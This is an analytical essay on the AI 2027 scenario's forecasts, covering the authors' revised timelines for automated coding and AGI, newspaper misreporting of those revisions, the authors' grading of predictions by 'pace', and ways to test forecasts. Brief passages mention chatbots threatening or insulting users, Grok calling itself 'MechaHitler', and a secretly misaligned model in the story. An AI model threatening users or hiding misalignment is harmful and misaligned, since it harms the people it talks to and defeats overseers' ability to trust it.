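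The August dates also aren't quite comparable with the earlier ones. The AI Futures Project admits that it hadn't made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that its forecasters had made different assumptions about this. They now all assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by November 2028 on that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out by then, would put the overall chance at 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

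### The automated coder

The main change in April 2026 was to the forecast dates for the automated coder. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The main reason was that coding agents had improved faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had updated its tests of AI's time horizons. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon doubled every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, where both had previously used 5.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, that he reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

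Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling, so the lower bar alone brings his date forward by about that much. That is roughly a third of the total change, and it comes from a new opinion about what the milestone requires rather than a new measurement of AI progress.

In August the project added two other ways to estimate the date. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guess is that AI currently makes programmers at leading companies 2 times as fast, and he thinks an automated coder would correspond to 20 times. The gain over working without AI would then have to grow from 1 to 19. He guesses that the gain doubles every five months, so this would take about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, ending in May 2028.

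The forecast's weakest input is today's uplift, meaning how much AI already speeds up work. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR itself considers too low, while responses to a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4 times. If nothing else changes, the forecast date is spring 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and autumn 2027 with an uplift of 4.

Kokotajlo got almost the same answer from all three methods, which made him slightly more confident. But the same few people guessed the inputs to all three, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his inputs.

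Kokotajlo also forecasts a third milestone, the full automation of AI research. Rodriguez and Cox report that in late July his median for this was the end of 2028. The dates mid-2028, the end of 2028 and mid-2029, which were attributed to him within a few months, may therefore refer to three different milestones, without any change in his forecasts.

### November 2025 and the newspapers

In November 2025, Kokotajlo agreed in a post that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added that the team's timelines, already longer than 2027 at publication, were now a bit longer, and that he was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Readers objected to having a year in the title, and Kokotajlo defended it. On November 22, the team added the foreword note describing 2027 as its modal year.

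His post compared the world with the story and his current forecast with his old one. His median had moved by two years, from 2028 to 2030. People who knew only the title would probably have concluded that he had changed 2027 to 2030, but the story's date was already a year earlier than his median before the story was published.

The note didn't prevent further confusion. On December 31 the project released a new forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the new model puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one did. Newspapers soon reported that a leading expert had moved back his date for the end of the world. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which has nearly the same headline as a Guardian report, opens by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for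 AI doom". The Washington Post's headline, as the AI Futures Project lists it, was *The world has a few more years*.

The project published a list of errors on January 27:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident about 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the team's old modal year with a single run of the new model at median parameters, which can differ from the model's median. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.
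- The same four papers treated the default dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although they came from Lifland's parameters.

The authors' AGI dates from April 2025 and January 2026 give an idea of how much such mistakes matter. Here a year without a month counts as the middle of that year:

| Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median, 2028 | Kokotajlo's median, December 2030 | 2.5 years |
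| Kokotajlo's mode, 2027 | Kokotajlo's median, December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's mode, 2027 | Lifland's median, January 2035 | 7.5 years |

Only the first row measures a change of mind. The modes in these forecasts are earlier than the medians, so comparing an old mode with a new median shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

The newspapers got the direction right. The project also accepted some of the blame, calling the comparison "wrong, but tricky" because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new modes very prominently. A journalist who wanted to compare medians would have had to look for Kokotajlo's old one in places such as Alexander's launch post. The project has since changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters.

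One reader of the clarification suggested using "words of estimative probability", a convention from intelligence analysis that ties phrases such as "almost certain" to fixed ranges of odds. This could help with a phrase like "best guess", but it would help less with "modal", which already has an exact meaning that many people don't know.

In April 2025, Harms predicted a backlash, but he expected some unlikely event to cause it. The first wave came only nine months after the scenario's publication, without such an event. Progress had been a bit slower than in the scenario, and a revised model was enough to draw press coverage.

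Some people also worry that audiences will stop taking dated warnings seriously. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the authors honestly believed the timeline or wanted to scare people, which the post's writer fears would amount to crying wolf. A reply, apparently from one of the authors, says that they honestly thought the timeline was that short. Their estimate had since moved about a year later, to a 50% chance by the end of 2028. The reply answers the charge of insincerity well, but most people who remember the title won't see it.

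### How the authors graded the story

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first grades in February 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each measurable prediction a "pace of progress". If a measure took nine months to reach a level it reaches in six months in the scenario, its pace is 6/9, or about 67%. They put the overall pace at roughly 65%.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo are more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, so they didn't want those seven to dominate. They averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Averaging all 15 directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason for preferring the lower figures seems sensible, but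 averaging directly would also have been reasonable and would have made the story look much more accurate.

Here are some of the individual results:

| | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
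| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Even a prediction about a test score can be hard to grade. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, credits Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% on SWE-bench Verified in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% at the end of September, and calls this remarkably close to the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo give Opus 4.1 only 74.5%. The higher figures probably come from letting the model make several attempts and submitting the best one. A participant in the discussion pointed out that August was only about four months after AI 2027 came out. A score that arrives in six months instead of four represents 67% of the predicted pace, even if "a month or two late" sounds close.

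The grade for time horizons depends on what counts as the prediction. The real horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 66% of the pace in the graph the team had shared at the time, which contained an error.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for the uplift that AI gives to AI research. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about the level of uplift, not how fast it was growing. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR hadn't yet published its study finding that AI tools slowed programmers down when AI 2027 came out.

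In an invented example, a team estimates uplift at 1.2 at the start of a year and predicts 1.5 at the end. The year ends at 1.25, but by then the team has learned that the starting figure was really 1.05. This correction raises the share of the predicted 0.3 gain that was achieved from 17% to 67%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were on pace. For example, AI agents that could book trips did appear and did struggle to become popular. The authors gave themselves little credit for a passage on how companies train models to follow written rules, because it was already true when they wrote it.

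Another prediction was too vague to grade. In the story, incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users, have stopped by late 2025. A footnote limits this to behaviour that users didn't provoke. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", but users had partly provoked it, so the authors left open whether the prediction held.

The scenario was most clearly wrong about the size of the leading company's advantage, which the slowdown ending relies on. Harms expected several companies to stay close together and has been right so far.

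### The higher grade in August 2026

The project later raised its estimate to about 75%, and in August 2026 to a range of 70% to 90%. AI may have sped up relative to the story, but the authors also changed what they graded. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the slow SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 computing predictions. They also stopped grading the leading Chinese company's computing budget because they lacked data. Dropping expired predictions makes sense when estimating current speed, but part of the rise could come from removing the poor SWE-bench result.

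The authors say their biggest error was their prediction about public awareness of AI. The survey they had chosen showed no progress, although they felt that people were talking about AI much more than a year earlier. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. In the discussion of the August update, a critic trusted the survey over the authors' impression, because forecasters spend their time among people who care about AI. One of the authors agreed that outsiders with no other information should trust the survey more.

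But that author also suggested that public awareness perhaps shouldn't have been part of the estimate, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. That is a fair point about timelines, but leaving public awareness out of a grade for the whole story would be less fair, especially after that part had turned out badly.

The authors think the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss. In the story, China merges its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The authors think they would probably have heard if this had happened. Some of the chapter's numbers still look about right. For example, it puts Chinese models six months behind the best American ones, and the August update puts the real gap at about seven months.

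### What a pace of 65% can show

Dividing the time from publication to an event in the story by the pace converts the pace into a date. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, so this takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after about 32.5 months.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
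| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |

These dates assume the pace stays the same, which the authors don't believe. In February they expected AI companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly. After allowing for this, they moved their 65% estimate to a takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

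The pace also comes from the part of the scenario that was easiest to predict. AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends through the end of 2026, then describes faster progress in 2027 because AI is doing the research. If that acceleration is weaker than the authors think, the pace could stay near 75% until the takeoff is due and then drop sharply. They acknowledged in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say confidently whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

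Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone can expect AGI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmark scores are weak evidence about AGI. How much benchmark scores indicate about AGI is one of the main disagreements between Lifland and Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI. Accurate predictions of those scores therefore can't show which of them is right.

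A pace below 100% is slower than AI 2027 but not necessarily slower than the authors expected, because their medians were later than the story. In the story, AI reaches the human level in about mid-2027, 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was in 2028, about 39 months after publication, which implies a pace of 69%. Lifland's was in 2031, about 75 months after publication, which implies 36%. So the February grade was close to the pace implied by Kokotajlo's median and much faster than the pace implied by Lifland's. This isn't strong evidence against Lifland, who could have expected most of the delay to come later.

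Grading a story by its pace can also make it harder to refute. At 75% of the story's pace, the world in mid-August 2026 had only reached April in the story, and the events of mid-2026 weren't due until about the end of the year. By that measure, the authors graded themselves too harshly on China. But anyone could excuse a missing event this way for years. A forecaster who uses a pace should say in advance how late an event can be before the prediction counts as wrong.

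Kokotajlo now uses the grades as evidence for new forecasts. He writes a detailed story, waits, checks whether events are roughly on track, and adjusts his expectations to be faster or slower. In August he thought that a 75% pace implied an automated coder in mid-2027, so he moved his forecast one month earlier. An adjustment this small seems about right, since the story's date originally came from his own median.

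### Testing a mode, a median and single events

If a forecaster's modal year passes without AGI, that is weak evidence against the forecaster. Suppose we are undecided between a forecaster who gives AGI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, as Kokotajlo reportedly did in August, and a sceptic who gives it 3%. If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecaster had given that outcome 77% and the sceptic 97%, so our confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 0.77/(0.77 + 0.97), or about 44%. If AGI does arrive by then, it should rise to 88%. Because a hit would change our confidence much more than a miss, critics shouldn't treat January 1, 2028 as a decisive test.

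A single median is also a weak test, since the event should come later than its median date half the time. A set of medians can be a better one. If someone gives accurate medians for 20 unrelated events, the chance that five or fewer happen by their dates is only about 2%, so that result would suggest the medians were too early. But AI milestones are related, and a slowdown in AI progress would delay all of them, so 20 forecasts about AI may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Kokotajlo's AGI medians since 2018 are all forecasts of the same event.

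Before the event happens, people can also look at how a forecaster's median changes. If the date moves five years later every five years, others can predict the next revision, and the forecaster should have made it already. The project announced its April update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and Kokotajlo's revisions since 2025 have gone in both directions.

However, some movement towards later dates is normal, even when nothing surprising has happened and the forecaster has made no mistake. The forecaster in the invented example of modes and medians gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and has a median in 2030. If 2027 passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the halfway point of the remaining 80% is in 2032, so the median moves by more than two years.

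Single events from a story give quicker and more varied tests. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has a series of questions about AI 2027. Users of a prediction market with play money can also bet on several events in Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*. In March 2026 it had these prices:

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| The leading company has $45 billion of revenue in 2026 | 70% |
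| The mainstream view shifts from hype that may fade to "the next big thing" | 62% |
| AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches | 48% |
| A company has released a model trained with 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2025 | 28% |
| China nationalises AI research | 9% |

These chances add up to 2.17, so traders expected about two of the five to come true. If the events were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.5%. Two correct predictions would therefore be an ordinary result for the story, and a critic who demanded all five would be asking for more than the traders expected.

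The price for the large model is odd because the deadline had passed months earlier. Traders may still have been unsure whether anyone had trained one, since AI companies often keep their training runs secret. Lifland and Kokotajlo had the same difficulty in February. Their best guess was that nobody had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they couldn't rule out that someone had.

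The market's creator refuses questions that can't be settled accurately, which is reasonable but excludes much of what matters in AI 2027. Revenue figures and test scores are easy to check, but it is much harder to tell whether a company's best model is secretly misaligned, and in the story the committee has to vote without knowing.
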